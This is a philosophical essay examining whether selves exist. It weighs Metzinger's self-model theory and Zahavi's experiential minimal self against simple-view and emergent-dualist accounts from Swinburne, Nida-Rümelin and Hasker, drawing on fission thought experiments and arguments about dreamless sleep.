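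So "I exist" is true whenever anyone thinks it. Schmidt sums up Metzinger's position as "You, I, we do not exist", which goes further than this analysis. The thinker exists, but she may be wrong to experience herself as independent, unchanging and indivisible.

The analysis assumes that the system is physical. Descartes would agree that every thought has a thinker, but would insist that the thinker is a soul. Metzinger concedes that naturalism, roughly the view that minds belong entirely to the natural world, needs independent support. His account of "I" therefore explains how people could refer to themselves if there were no souls, but it does not show that there are none.

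### The organism, the model and its content

Metzinger rejects three candidates for the self. One is the organism, though the *Précis* does little more than state that "an organism is not a self". His list of the self's supposed features provides a reason. A substantial self would be indivisible, unchanging at its core and able to exist alone, whereas an organism has parts, replaces its matter and dies without air. This will not persuade philosophers who identify the self with the organism, because they do not require a self to have those features.

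Metzinger holds that the self-model is only a complex brain state. It changes from moment to moment, and nobody with a sense of being someone feels like a pattern of neural activity. The organism, rather than the pattern itself, sees and decides, and it does so partly by means of the pattern.

The content of the model fits the experience best, since it includes the sense of being one lasting individual. But Metzinger regards content as an abstract property of the brain state, as meaning is a property of ink marks on a page, and an abstract property cannot feel pain or act. He concludes in *Being No One* that no single entity, inside the system or outside it, directly corresponds to the feeling of being a self.

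Tim Bayne, whose view Schmidt compares with Metzinger's, accepts a similar account of the brain but thinks that selves exist. He holds that they are "merely intentional", meaning that they exist only as something experience is about, a virtual centre around which it is organised. He thinks that this is as real as selves get, and that talk of selves doesn't need to refer to anything more. Metzinger can accept all of Bayne's facts. They disagree about whether to count something as existing when it exists only in a representation. If a mapmaker drew a bridge that nobody built, most people would say that the bridge doesn't exist. Bayne has to argue that selves are different, because a centre for experience is all that anyone could reasonably have wanted a self to be.

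### Whether anything else requires a self

There might be reasons to believe in selves besides the experience of being one. According to a review of the handbook in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Metzinger finds "no empirical evidence and no truly convincing conceptual argument" for a self in his 2011 chapter. He rejects the substantial self along with other substances because current physical theory does not include substances among the basic building blocks of reality. In a 2016 Nautilus interview, *You Can’t Upload Your “Self” Into Virtual Reality*, he said that opening people's heads has revealed nothing that could be a self.

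Examining brains proves little about whether selves exist. Kai Vogeley and Shaun Gallagher, who review the brain research in the same handbook, find no area that specialises in representing oneself, but they also endorse Dennett's warning that looking for selves in the brain is a category mistake. People who believe in souls don't expect a brain examination to reveal one. The appeal to physics is a better argument against souls, but it works only against selves that are supposed to be basic. Hearts and bicycles exist, although they aren't among the basic building blocks in physics either.

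A defender might treat the self as a hidden theoretical posit that explains what people do or what they find when they look inwards. Metzinger replies that she can't then also claim to experience the self directly, because introspection would never reveal its true nature. The reviewer is unconvinced, since people might be aware of some real aspects of a self whose nature remained hidden. That seems right, since people could see and drink water long before anyone knew its chemistry. But this shows only that such a self is possible. The defender still has to name something that the self would explain and that an organism with a self-model would not.

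The reviewer suggests that morality might be an example, because ethical and political theories posit selves too. In the handbook, John Campbell sides with John Perry, who thinks the self is essential for explaining action and responsibility. An impersonal description of an act would never give anyone a reason to feel responsible for it. Metzinger's best reply is that a nurse who made a promise must be able to think "*I* promised", and that this thought can refer to the organism that promised. He also accepts that there are persons. Morality may well need persons and first-person thoughts, but neither requires an inner substance.

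Some people will still find a world without selves unimaginable. Metzinger suggests that this may be because of how their brains happen to work. He even claims in *Being No One* that nobody can really believe the self-model theory. If so, a reader's incredulity isn't evidence for or against the theory.

### From "unneeded" to "non-existent"

Metzinger uses parsimony, the principle that theories should not assume more entities than they need, to argue that no selves exist. In a passage that *The Problem With Metzinger* quotes, he writes that selves "fulfill no indispensable explanatory function", so it is not necessary or rational to assume that they exist. Taken literally, this is a reason not to believe in selves, which is weaker than a reason to believe that there are none. Similarly, a detective who can explain a burglary with one burglar has no reason to assume there was a second, but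 she hasn't shown that the first one worked alone.

Probability theory helps to show how much parsimony can add. Let S be the hypothesis that an organism comes with a substantial self, N the hypothesis that it doesn't, and E the fact that it feels like someone. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

P(S | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | N)] × [P(S) / P(N)]

If a self-model would produce the feeling in either case, E is equally probable on both hypotheses. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so the feeling doesn't change the odds and isn't evidence for or against a self.

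Parsimony affects the last ratio, the odds before anyone considers the feeling. Both sides accept the organism and its self-model, but S adds another entity, of a kind not known elsewhere, which is a reason to start with low odds. The argument can therefore make a substantial self improbable, and how improbable depends on what the self is supposed to be. An immortal soul is a large addition, but parsimony gives no reason to reject a self that is only an aspect of experience, because it adds no further entity.

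This argument assumes that a self-model would produce the feeling of being a self even if no self existed. If Metzinger has explained only how organisms keep track of their own bodies, the feeling may be more probable with a self than without one, and it would again count as evidence for selves.

Kenneth Einar Himma doubts that a theory of this kind could ever show what exists. In a 2003 review of Metzinger's book, he takes up a puzzle from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: I did not exist until a particular organism formed, so why did that organism give rise to me and not to someone else? Himma argues that a complete map from brain states to conscious states would not answer this question, and that replacing "my self" with "my self-model" only rewords it. A dualist can accept that conscious states depend on brain states and still posit a mental substance, explaining that certain states are mine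 because I am the substance that has them.

In *Being No One*, Metzinger responds that nobody can really imagine having been someone else. Himma thinks this is not enough, since my existence would still depend on one particular body, and that link would still need explaining. A better reply is that the dualist has the same problem. A person who is told that her experiences belong to a certain soul can ask why she is that soul and not another. If the dualist may say that nothing further needs explaining, Metzinger may say the same about the organism. On his analysis, "I" refers to whichever system is thinking the thought, so there is no extra fact about why this system turned out to be me.

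Himma also objects that Metzinger's models are conceptual tools, and that concepts do not settle what exists. For example, calling particles in the shape of a chair "an object" doesn't show that the world contains a chair in addition to the particles. He is right that a theory of self-experience cannot by itself rule out selves. To rule them out, Metzinger also needs an appeal to parsimony and the claim that nothing else requires positing a self, and the *Précis* defends neither at any length.

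### Who is deceived

One objection to the claim that there are no selves is that nobody would be left to suffer the illusion of being one. Metzinger invites this objection when he writes that we confuse ourselves with the content of our self-models. On the last page of *Being No One*, he withdraws the phrase, calling it "only an introductory metaphor", and writes that there is "no one whose illusion the conscious self could be". But he uses the phrase again two years later in the *Précis*, where he says that the organism is what is confused.

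The later answer is better. A fuel gauge can show a full tank when the tank is empty, even if nobody is looking at it, so a representation can be false without deceiving anyone. An organism can also have a false model of itself and act on it. But a gauge has no experiences, and the illusion of being a self is supposed to be conscious. It seems to the nurse that she is a single, lasting thing. If this requires a subject, Metzinger should say that the organism is the subject. This answers the objection, but it requires him to give up the more dramatic claim that there is no one there.

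His version of Plato's cave has the same difficulty. Plato imagined prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a cave wall and take them for real things. In Metzinger's retelling, the cave is the organism, the fire is the activity of its brain, and the shadows are its conscious models of the world and of itself. One of Plato's prisoners escapes, but Metzinger says there is no prisoner, because "the cave is empty". In *The Problem With Metzinger*, Graham Harman replies that what matters is whether anything is watching the wall. On Metzinger's account, the cave itself seems to be watching, and Harman would call that watcher a self. Metzinger can decline to call it a self, but if he denies that anything is watching, there is no illusion left for him to explain.

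Schmidt argues that the idea of hallucinating a self is incoherent. A hallucination resembles a perception and could in principle have been one. Someone who hallucinates a voice would have been right if a person had been speaking, and others could have checked. The feeling of being someone involves nothing to see, hear or touch. There aren't accurate and inaccurate versions of it, so Schmidt questions whether the distinction between appearance and reality applies to it.

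Metzinger could give up the word "hallucination" without losing much. The feeling in déjà vu of having been somewhere before isn't a sight or a sound, but it can still be wrong. An experience can be mistaken if it presents things as being a certain way and they could be otherwise. If I experience myself as having a core that never changes, I may be mistaken. It is much harder to see how I could be mistaken in merely feeling that I am someone, since there is at least an organism having the feeling. Schmidt's objection therefore protects the bare feeling of being someone but not the belief in a substantial self.

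The argument's first premise assumes that people experience themselves as substances, and Metzinger's own doubts about introspection make it look less secure. In Metzinger and colleagues' interview, he denied that introspection is authoritative about the simplest form of self-experience and called reports about the "innermost core" of the conscious self highly dubious. If they are, he can't simply rely on them when he says what kind of self people experience themselves as being.

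### Parts, effects and wholes

Harman's main charge is that Metzinger eliminates the self in two ways. He "undermines" it by reducing it to the unconscious brain processes that produce it. He also "overmines" it by reducing it to its place in the whole of experience and to its effects, as when he explains the sense of remaining the same person by constancy in how the system functions. *The Problem With Metzinger* compares the self to the John Hancock Building, which is real even though it is made of girders, and is more than the sum of its effects because it has those effects by being that building. Harman also points out that children do not stop being real because their parents produced them, and that losing a few brain cells to vodka need not change who a person is.

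These examples refute the principle that anything with causes or parts is unreal. Metzinger should not hold that principle, since it would imply that organisms are unreal too, and his argument doesn't need it. He argues that nothing requires us to believe in selves. We do have to believe in the Hancock Building, because people can see, enter and measure it. It is also legitimate to explain both how something arises and what it does, and then ask whether anything is left over.

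But Harman has a point about the passages in which Metzinger goes straight from "it is a process" to "it is not a thing". A whirlpool is a process, and it exists. A whole may also have features that its parts lack, and a full account of the parts would not show that those features were unreal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Galen Strawson accepts that all things are best thought of as processes but still believes in subjects of experience. The subject he defends consists only of experience and exists only while the experience lasts. Metzinger cannot show that this subject doesn't exist by showing that a brain process produces it, because Strawson already takes it to be physical.

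## The view that every experience contains a thin self

Metzinger's appeal to parsimony works best against selves that would be extra things in the world, such as souls. Dan Zahavi defends a self that is not an extra thing, because he thinks a complete description of an experience already describes a self. Zahavi works in phenomenology, the tradition that Edmund Husserl founded around 1900 to study experience as people live through it.

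### What stays the same when the contents change

A woman looks at an oak in a park and then at the bench beside it. That evening she remembers the bench, and later she imagines the oak without its leaves. What she is conscious of changes, and so does her way of being conscious of it. Zahavi, who uses a similar series with an apple and a lemon, thinks something stays the same, because her first and last experiences differ less radically from each other than either does from someone else's experience. Each is present to her in a way it could be to nobody else. He calls this constant feature "first-personal givenness" and identifies the experiential self with it.

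On this view, the thin self belongs to *how* a person experiences things, not to *what* she experiences. She won't find it by searching for another item alongside the green of the leaves and the grain of the bench, because it isn't a sensory quality or a sum of such qualities. She doesn't have to attend to it, have a word for herself or think of herself as different from other people, so a small child can have it too. Zahavi thinks that anyone who denies it must say either that their own mind isn't present to them at all, or that it is present to them in the same way as other people's minds are.

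A third option is to grant that the woman knows her own experiences in a special way but deny that they share a felt feature. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018), a reply to his critics, Zahavi discusses Howell and Thompson, who accuse him of confusing a fact about knowledge with a fact about experience. He answers that feeling joy is plainly a different experience from seeing joy in a friend's face. It is, but seeing a friend's joy is also an experience of one's own, and on his view it is just as first-personal as feeling joy. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate what the first-personal element adds.

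Zahavi's main argument doesn't depend on introspection. Suppose people became aware of their experiences only by reflecting on them, which makes them objects of a further thought. They would then have to recognise those objects as their own. The man who took his reflection in a shop window for a shabby stranger might realise his mistake when the stranger raised an arm just as he did, but only if he already knew, without looking in the glass, that he was raising his arm. To identify anything as myself, I must find something true of it that I already know to be true of me. If all self-knowledge depended on such identification, it could never begin. Zahavi concludes that reflection depends on a more basic, pre-reflective self-awareness, which doesn't treat the experience as an object.

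This is a good argument that some self-awareness comes without identification, but it doesn't follow that every experience includes it. A creature that never reflects has no reflective self-knowledge for the argument to explain. Krueger's *The Who and the How of Experience* describes an older argument, from the seventh-century Indian Buddhist Dharmakīrti, that is meant to cover all experience. Suppose a mental state were conscious only because a second state made it an object of awareness. The second state would need a third to make it conscious, and so on without end. Dharmakīrti concludes that conscious states must be aware of themselves. Higher-order theorists can avoid the regress by saying that the second state can be unconscious. Jean-Paul Sartre, on whom Zahavi draws, thought it unacceptable to start from something unconscious, but the regress alone doesn't rule it out.

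### "For me" or merely "in me"

In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel defend the same feature under another name. When the woman sees the oak, there is something it is like *for her* to see it, and this "for her" is also part of remembering the bench. The phrase has two readings. On the deflationary one, it means only that the experience occurs in someone. An experience can't exist without an experiencer, just as horse-riding can't exist without a horse, but nothing in the experience need reflect this.

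In *The Time of the Self*, Zahavi (2012) rejects a view of this kind held by John Searle. According to Searle, we can't make sense of seeing without supposing a point of view, though nobody sees the point of view itself. In the same way, he argues, we must suppose that experiences occur to a self, though nobody experiences the self. Zahavi and Kriegel hold instead that for-me-ness is part of what an experience is like. They accept the strong claim that this is true of all conscious states, not just the weak claim that it is true of some.

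Zahavi and Kriegel support the claim that every experience has for-me-ness by comparing someone who consciously sees a yellow lemon with someone whose brain registers the same colour and shape unconsciously, as happens in blindsight, where people respond to things they say they can't see. Both brains represent the lemon, but only the conscious state presents it *to someone*. A defender of the deflationary reading can agree and say that the blindsighted person simply lacks consciousness of the lemon. If "presents it to someone" means no more than "is conscious", every experience has for-me-ness, but only by definition. Zahavi and Kriegel come close to accepting this when they call for-me-ness the most fundamental fact about consciousness and just as mysterious as consciousness itself.

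Hume reported that he could never catch himself without a perception. Defenders of the thin self can accept this, because they hold that no experience can consist of nothing but for-me-ness. On their view, Hume was looking for something that could not exist on its own. But their claim that every experience has for-me-ness is hard to check. We normally learn what a feature contributes by comparing cases with and without it, and if for-me-ness is universal, no conscious case lacks it.

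A thin self might explain how people can report their experiences immediately. If you ask someone who is reading what she is doing, she can tell you at once, and the answer isn't news to her. One explanation is that she was aware of her experience all along. The philosopher Joseph Schear suggests instead that she has a standing capacity to become aware of it. He points out that she could also tell you at once that the world is more than five minutes old, though she surely wasn't conscious of that while she read. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that she has had years to learn the age of the world, whereas she can report hearing a knock on the door as soon as she hears it. They add that a capacity must rest on something actual, as a vase is fragile because its glass is thin.

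Their reply answers the comparison with the age of the world but not Schear's proposal. An unconscious process might be ready to report whatever becomes conscious, and could do so just as fast. Other critics compare Zahavi to someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. Zahavi finds it mysterious that reflection could light up an experience that was dark before. It may be mysterious, but this is a gap in our understanding of reflection and weak evidence about what experience is like before anyone reflects.

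### Why he calls it a self

The philosopher Marie Guillot distinguishes awareness of an experience, awareness of the person who has it, and awareness that the experience is one's own. She doubts that the first must bring the other two with it. Zahavi largely agrees. When he runs for a bus, he says, his mind is on the bus, and he isn't aware of owning his experiences. But he denies that the self is something additional to the experience that one could be aware of or miss. If the self *is* the first-personal character of experience, then anyone who is aware of an experience first-personally is already aware of her self. This inference is valid, but it depends mostly on defining the self this way.

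Strawson, in *Radical self-awareness*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route:

1. All awareness involves awareness of itself.
2. Awareness is a property of a subject.
3. Whoever is aware of a property of something is aware of that thing.
4. So all awareness involves awareness of its subject.

The third premise is true only in a weak sense, in which a subject can be aware of itself without recognizing itself. The man at the shop window was aware of himself in this sense when he saw how shabby his coat was, although he didn't realize he was looking at himself. Strawson's argument could show that every subject is aware of itself in this sense without showing that every subject feels like someone.

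Zahavi still wants the word "self" because he opposes the view that experiences are at bottom anonymous, and he insists that the difference between one person's stream of consciousness and another's is real, not a convention. He suggests replacing "subject of experience" with "subjectivity of experience", since a subject sounds like something that might exist by itself, and his self can't. It is not a soul, and it is neither prior to experience nor independent of the world. It doesn't need a sharp boundary with the world either. He remarks that the sea and the beach are different even though the line between them moves all the time.

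Zahavi also does not think the experiential self is all there is to being a self. People make promises, hold values, feel ashamed and tell stories about their lives, and he thinks these aspects of selfhood need their own accounts. If a man has completely forgotten a decision that led to his whole career, for example, the experiential self gives us no grounds for calling the decision his, so Zahavi turns to the man's life story and his place among other people. He considers much of the dispute over whether the thin feature deserves the name "self" to be verbal.

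### A night without dreams

If a self is a feature of experience, it is unclear what happens to it when experience stops. The nurse who sleeps without dreaming has no experiences for several hours. Strawson, Zahavi and Barry Dainton all tie the self closely to experience, but each gives a different account of what happens to her self during that time.

Strawson argues that every experience has a subject, because a feeling such as pain requires something that feels it. This claim leaves open what the subject is and how long it lasts. He then imagines the neural activity that makes up a person's present experience existing without the rest of the brain or body. The experience would still exist, and so would its subject, so he concludes that this activity is enough for a subject. He also holds that there is no subject where there is no experience.

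Strawson contrasts this "thin" conception with two others in the *Metaphysics* part of his book *Selves* (2009): the subject as the whole human being, and the subject as a lasting presence inside. On both of these, a subject can be asleep. Strawson counts Descartes among his predecessors, because Descartes thought that a mind cannot exist without thinking. But Descartes also thought that the mind never stops thinking, so his thin subject could live for ever. Strawson assumes that there are gaps, so on his view no self exists in the nurse's bed at three in the morning, and the one that exists at seven is new. *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019) quotes his description of such selves as following one another "like pearls on a string".

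Most people believe they will be there tomorrow, and they fear tomorrow's pain as their own. According to *The I in Me*, a review in the London Review of Books, Strawson regards this belief as probably an illusion. The review presents his challenge as the question of what, apart from the human being, loses consciousness late at night and regains it in the morning.

Dainton argues that a self need only be capable of consciousness, not actually conscious. He starts from the conviction that an unbroken stream of consciousness could not begin as yours and end as somebody else's. Even if personality and beliefs changed completely along the way, he thinks the same self would continue as long as experience continued without a break. This raises what he calls the bridge problem, because the nurse's evening and morning belong to two streams with a gap between them. His solution is that the nurse remains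 capable of consciousness while asleep, so the same self persists through the night.

In *The Time of the Self*, Zahavi objects that Dainton saves the self by abandoning the experience-based approach. Dainton grants that on his view the difference between being conscious and unconscious is comparatively minor. That may not bother anyone who wants to know what persists through sleep. But a capacity for experience presumably belongs to a brain, so a materialist could ask why the self isn't just the brain or organism that has it.

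Zahavi's position lies between the other two. He agrees with Strawson that the experiential self doesn't exist during dreamless sleep, but he thinks the nurse has the same self in the morning. Experiences are hers because she lives through them first-personally, which doesn't require an uninterrupted stream. From her perspective, the night leaves no long gap. Remembering how embarrassed she was yesterday seems no different from remembering how embarrassed she was an hour ago.

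This shows that the gap doesn't *feel* like a break between selves, but Strawson never said it did. If a new self woke up each morning with the old one's memories, remembering yesterday would feel exactly as it does now. It doesn't help to say that the nurse lived through yesterday's experiences first-personally either, because someone did, and the question is whether it was the same self. Zahavi thinks that anyone who asks for more than a shared first-personal character is "looking for the wrong kind of identity". He also concedes that the experiential self may not last as long as a human life.

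Against Strawson, he argues that if my life contained a series of distinct selves, they would be related to one another roughly as I am to other people, which he finds absurd. But the comparison is unfair to Strawson, because this morning's self shares a body with yesterday's and inherits its memories and debts, while I have no such connection to a stranger.

### Subjectivity without a self

Some of Zahavi's closest critics accept nearly everything he says about experience. Miri Albahari, whose work draws on Buddhism, distinguishes two ways in which an experience can be someone's. A subject has perspectival ownership of an experience when it presents itself to that subject as it does to no other. Personal ownership requires the subject to identify with the experience as *mine* or as part of *me*, and so to draw a boundary around itself. Albahari thinks people build up the sense of a separate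 self by repeatedly identifying with experiences. She considers this self an illusion because it seems to precede and produce its thoughts but actually depends on them. In her view, all that really exists besides the experiences is a "witness-consciousness", a unified and unbroken awareness of them.

Zahavi replies that Albahari has defined the self too narrowly. People don't ordinarily use the word "self" for something that learning a language, falling in love or losing a child could never change, and developmental psychologists don't study such a thing. He adds that her witness-consciousness, which is unchanging and independent of the experiences it observes, resembles the traditional self much more than his experiential self does. Both points are fair, but Albahari can still accept the feature of experience that Zahavi calls the experiential self and deny that there is a self of the kind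 she defined.

Georges Dreyfus accepts that consciousness is aware of itself and that a person's experiences at any one moment form a unity. But he denies that anything has lasted from his childhood in Switzerland to his adult life in the United States. Zahavi answers with Husserl's analysis of hearing a melody. If I heard only the present note, I would never hear a melody. So my hearing must at each moment include an awareness of the notes that have just passed (which Husserl calls retention) and an anticipation of those about to come (protention). It also retains my experience of hearing the earlier notes, which unifies the stream of consciousness without a separate self. Zahavi concludes that experiences can't be unified at a moment, as Dreyfus accepts they are, without some unity over time.

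The analysis makes it hard to believe in a strictly momentary subject. But it applies to experiences lasting a few bars of music, not the decades Dreyfus was talking about, and Zahavi admits that it doesn't establish a self that lasts from birth to death. He thinks it may be enough to support short-lived selves like Strawson's.

Krueger challenges this weak point by asking whether the experiential self is the stream of experience or a structure that every stream has. The stream changes constantly, so if the self is the stream, there are at best many brief selves and no lasting one. Dharmakīrti would have compared the mistake of seeing a lasting self in the stream to inferring from a candle's steady light that its flame is the same from one moment to the next. If the self is the structure, it might stay constant, but it would be empty and the same for everybody, and Krueger doubts that anything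 so formal could make an experience *mine*.

Zahavi's quick answer to the first half of this dilemma is that a theory with many selves hardly shows that there are none. But Krueger is arguing against a self that stays the same throughout life, and the existence of many brief selves would not show that such a self exists.

### Telling one subject from another

The second half is harder for Zahavi, because if every experience of every creature has first-personal givenness, it is unclear how that feature could distinguish my experiences from yours. Zahavi imagines that he has a clone with exactly the same mental and physical traits. An outside observer could tell the two apart only by their locations, but Zahavi could do so immediately, because only one of the two streams of experience is present to him first-personally. He says that anyone who raises the objection is mistakenly looking at the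 first-person perspective from outside.

Zahavi is right that he would never confuse the clone's headache with his own, but his clone could truthfully say the same. The word "here" works in a similar way. It always refers to the speaker's own place, but that doesn't explain why there are two places rather than one. Likewise, first-personal givenness lets each subject pick out its own experiences once there are two subjects, but it doesn't explain why there are two. Zahavi could reply that nothing more basic explains it, whereas a materialist will say that there are two subjects because there are two brains.

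Zahavi also argued in 2011 that anyone who gives up the self must give up "you" and "we" as well. *Being You — Or Not* (Zahavi 2024) uses this argument to challenge two recent authors. Jay Garfield, a scholar of Buddhism, denies that there are selves. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, defends a strong form of the view that we experience only what our brains represent. Zahavi says this view makes the experienced world a neuronal fantasy. He argues that neither author can account for a *real* other person. Drawing on Husserl, he holds that a proper understanding of "you" requires both real selves and a shared lifeworld, the everyday world that people inhabit together.

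The two halves of this challenge need different answers. When the nurse says "you" to a patient, she is talking to the human being in the bed, and someone who denies that there are selves can still believe that he exists. He must be more than a body, since she expects him to understand her and to have his own point of view. But a critic such as Dreyfus also accepts points of view, so the challenge is serious for people who deny subjectivity and much less so for people who deny only a lasting self. As for Seth, a brain may have to construct the patient's appearance for the nurse to see him, but her experience can still represent a man who is really there.

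### Where Metzinger agrees and where he doesn't

Metzinger, too, thinks people have a sense of self before they reflect. On his account, the nurse feels like herself as soon as she wakes, before she has thought about herself. He and Zahavi also agree that no soul underlies this feeling.

According to Zahavi and Kriegel, Metzinger takes the disowned thoughts of some people with schizophrenia to show that mineness isn't essential to experience. They reply that such a patient complains because the alien thoughts occur in her own mind. They think she may have lost the feeling of producing or endorsing the thoughts, but the thoughts are still present to her in a way that they are to nobody else.

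The two sides are partly talking about different things. In his 2018 reply, Zahavi distinguishes a minimal mineness, which is just this first-personal presence, from a more robust sense of familiarity and endorsement, which he allows may disappear altogether. The integration into the self-model that Metzinger says is missing seems closer to the robust kind. Metzinger could therefore grant that the patient has special access to the inserted thought without granting that she *feels* this access, because on the deflationary reading it is enough that the thought occurs in her. Her complaint doesn't settle whether Zahavi or Metzinger is right. Metzinger also appeals to severe depersonalisation and some religious experiences, while Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, argues that even drug-induced ego dissolution keeps a subjective dimension.

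They also differ over what exists. Zahavi thinks Metzinger denies selves partly because a fundamental account of reality can leave them out. He objects that, by that standard, chairs, operas and marriage ceremonies wouldn't exist either. Metzinger would have to reply that there is better evidence for these things than for selves. That is a good reply to someone who believes in souls, but it is less effective against Zahavi, whose self is a feature of experiences that Metzinger already believes in. Zahavi also avoids the phenomenological fallacy, so long as he doesn't infer anything beyond the experience itself.

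But he sometimes goes further and compares the unity of consciousness over time to pain. If I feel pain, I *am* in pain, and nobody can tell me that it only seems so. The comparison is plausible for a melody I am listening to now, but not for the nurse's conviction that she is the same self who went to bed last night, because she could have that conviction and be wrong.

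## The view that selves are substances or emerge from organisms

The nurse wakes up convinced that she is the same self who went to bed. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, and Martine Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher of mind, think she is right because a simple, non-physical self has continued to exist through the night. Balog, in *The Illusion of the Enduring Self*, uses Derek Parfit's name for this position, the simple view, and finds a classic statement of it in the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid wrote that his thoughts, actions and feelings change every moment, while the self they belong to is permanent.

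A simple self has no parts, and its identity over time doesn't consist in anything else. Defenders of "complex" theories hold that a later person is the same as an earlier one because enough of the body, brain, memory or character carries over. Swinburne thinks such continuity is at most evidence that the same soul is still there.

This is the substantial self that Metzinger denies. Swinburne also thinks it has its own causal powers, with events in the soul causing events in the brain. Metzinger's case against such a self relies on the claim that no conceptual argument shows it must exist, but Swinburne and Nida-Rümelin think they have such an argument.

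### One person, two successors

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* includes Swinburne's story of a mad surgeon who has captured three people, Alexandra, Alex and Sandra. He is going to divide Alexandra's cerebrum, then replace the left half of Alex's with her left half and the right half of Sandra's with her right half. Both resulting people will be conscious and will have the same degree of physical and mental continuity with Alexandra. The surgeon will then kill one of them, and he lets Alexandra choose which one before the operation. The puzzle is which she should choose if she wants to survive.

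Call Alexandra A and the two later people L and R. She can't be both of them, because identity is transitive:

if A = L and A = R, then L = R

But L and R are two people. The physical and psychological facts favour neither, so those facts can't make her one rather than the other. Swinburne thinks there surely is, or at least may be, a truth about whether she survives. If so, something else must settle it, and he concludes that she goes where her soul goes. He accepts that nobody could know where the soul has gone when a brain has been divided.

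Nida-Rümelin asks her readers to imagine undergoing such an operation. As Balog explains the argument, I can think of waking up as the person on the left or as the person on the right, and I grasp the difference by applying the word "I" first to one and then to the other. Nothing physical or psychological distinguishes the two outcomes. If they are nevertheless different, there are further facts about who I am, and Nida-Rümelin thinks these are most plausibly facts about simple selves.

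Swinburne also argues against the alternatives. A complex theorist has to say how much continuity is enough. If the answer is 55 per cent of the brain, it is hard to see why 54 wouldn't be enough, and if 45 per cent is enough, two people could qualify at once. Harold Noonan suggests that some cases have no answer. If I replace three legs of a table and keep the top, it may be neither true nor false that I still have the same table. Swinburne replies that the borders of this unclear zone would be arbitrary too.

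He also doesn't think people can be *partly* identical with someone. Suppose Alex is going to win a million dollars and Sandra is going to be tortured. If Alexandra were partly identical with each, she should expect something partly pleasant and partly unpleasant. But nobody will have that mixed experience, because Alex will be delighted, Sandra will be in agony, and neither will feel what the other feels.

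### The reductionist reply

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He believed that they exist, but that their existence consists only in bodies, experiences and the relations between them. He compared the simple self to Newton's absolute space. Physicists now think that an event has its place because of its relations to other events, and Parfit thought that an experience belongs to a particular life in the same way. On his view, once we know how each of the later people is related to Alexandra, there is nothing left to find out.

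William Hasker, a dualist, agrees with Swinburne that there are souls but doesn't think this argument establishes that. In his review, *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Hasker (2021) says that "surely there is a truth" is "persuasion, not argument", because it repeats what reductionists deny. He describes Tubby, a creature shaped like a rugby ball, who expects to split in two around his middle. Both halves will stay conscious and think of themselves as carrying on his life. If Tubby heard that one of them was going to die, he would be sorry, but he wouldn't worry about whether it would be him. Alexandra could learn to think like this. She could then look forward to the lottery win as something that will happen in her continuing life as Alex, without supposing that a part of her will enjoy it.

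Believing in a soul wouldn't end her worries. If her soul goes to Sandra, Alex must get another soul, and Alex will seem to remember a childhood that soul never had.

Balog questions whether anyone really grasps the difference between the two outcomes. The word "I" picks me out without describing me, so in imagination I can attach it to almost anything. I can imagine waking up tomorrow as a mouse, or having been Ludwig Wittgenstein, but that is poor evidence that either is possible. I can now tell myself apart from an exact twin with certainty, because I am aware of my own experience. But I have no such awareness of experiences that haven't happened yet, and after the operation neither successor could tell which of them was me. Balog suspects that people picture their consciousness as a tunnel leading to one future head or the other, and anyone who relies on that picture has already assumed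 the simple view.

Olson (2018), in *Swinburne's brain transplants*, similarly objects that Swinburne relies on claims about what is possible that he hasn't established. It may make sense to say that Alexandra wakes up as Alex, and also to say that she wakes up as Sandra, but it doesn't follow that both outcomes are possible.

Nida-Rümelin replies that anyone who sincerely believed the difference was an illusion would lose the ability to think about their own past and future in the first person. In her view, only conceptually impoverished beings could believe such a theory, and she counts that as a reason to reject it. (Separately, she also thinks that love and concern for the future depend on the simple view.) Balog answers that a reductionist can go on using "I" exactly as before, and that lasting illusions are common. Tables, for example, still look solid all the way through to people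 who know they aren't. Metzinger can agree, since he has his own explanation of why the belief in a self survives every argument against it.

Reductionists have to accept the uncomfortable idea that "Will I survive?" may have no answer beyond a description of what will happen. But the simple view has an uncomfortable consequence too. Parfit imagined a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's neurons. If there is always a definite answer to whether the person survives, then at some point replacing one more neuron brings a different person into existence. Swinburne finds this at least comprehensible, and points out that a butterfly's wings can set off a hurricane. His comparison doesn't help much, because everyone can see the difference a hurricane makes, whereas the person with one more new neuron might have the same memories, character and opinion about who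 she was.

### Crystals and consciousness

A self might also emerge from the organisation of the organism. Hasker (2021), in *Creation, bugs, and emergence*, distinguishes two kinds of emergence that are easy to confuse.

When a liquid crystallises, its molecules form a regular structure that none of them has on its own. The structure is new, but the molecules' existing properties explain it completely. This is an example of weak emergence, which Hasker calls "ordinary causal emergence" and finds everywhere in nature.

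In strong emergence, the whole has new causal powers that nobody could predict or explain from how the parts behave elsewhere. Laws may still govern when such powers appear, but scientists could discover those laws only by studying systems that already have the powers. Hasker's main example is consciousness. He thinks that someone who knew everything about neurons outside conscious brains could not predict that a brain would feel anything.

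No example of strong emergence is as secure as the crystal is as an example of weak emergence. Hasker notes that nineteenth-century chemists couldn't have predicted that water would be liquid at room temperature, and that quantum mechanics later made this predictable. Claims of strong emergence are therefore provisional unless the known laws are of a kind that could never explain the new feature. Hasker thinks consciousness meets that condition, but materialists disagree.

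Metzinger has no reason to object to weak emergence. A self-model is weakly emergent because it is a pattern of activity that no single neuron has, but he still denies that it is a self. A strongly emergent self would be something beyond what he thinks exists. The parties disagree, among other things, about whether its powers would affect the body.

### A soul that the brain produces

Hasker believes that sufficiently complex brains produce souls, a position he calls emergent dualism. On this view, the soul is a new individual that isn't made of particles, but the brain and nervous system generate and sustain it.

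He prefers this to the traditional belief that God creates every soul separately, partly because of animals. We assume that an angry bee feels something like anger, but not that its ghost survives when we swat it. If bees are conscious and consciousness requires a soul, then on the traditional view God would have to create a new soul for every bee that has ever lived. That view also makes it hard to see how minds could have evolved along with bodies. Swinburne has moved closer to Hasker's position over the years. According to Hasker, Swinburne now accepts that the development of the foetus causes a soul to exist, but still thinks God has to determine *which* soul it is.

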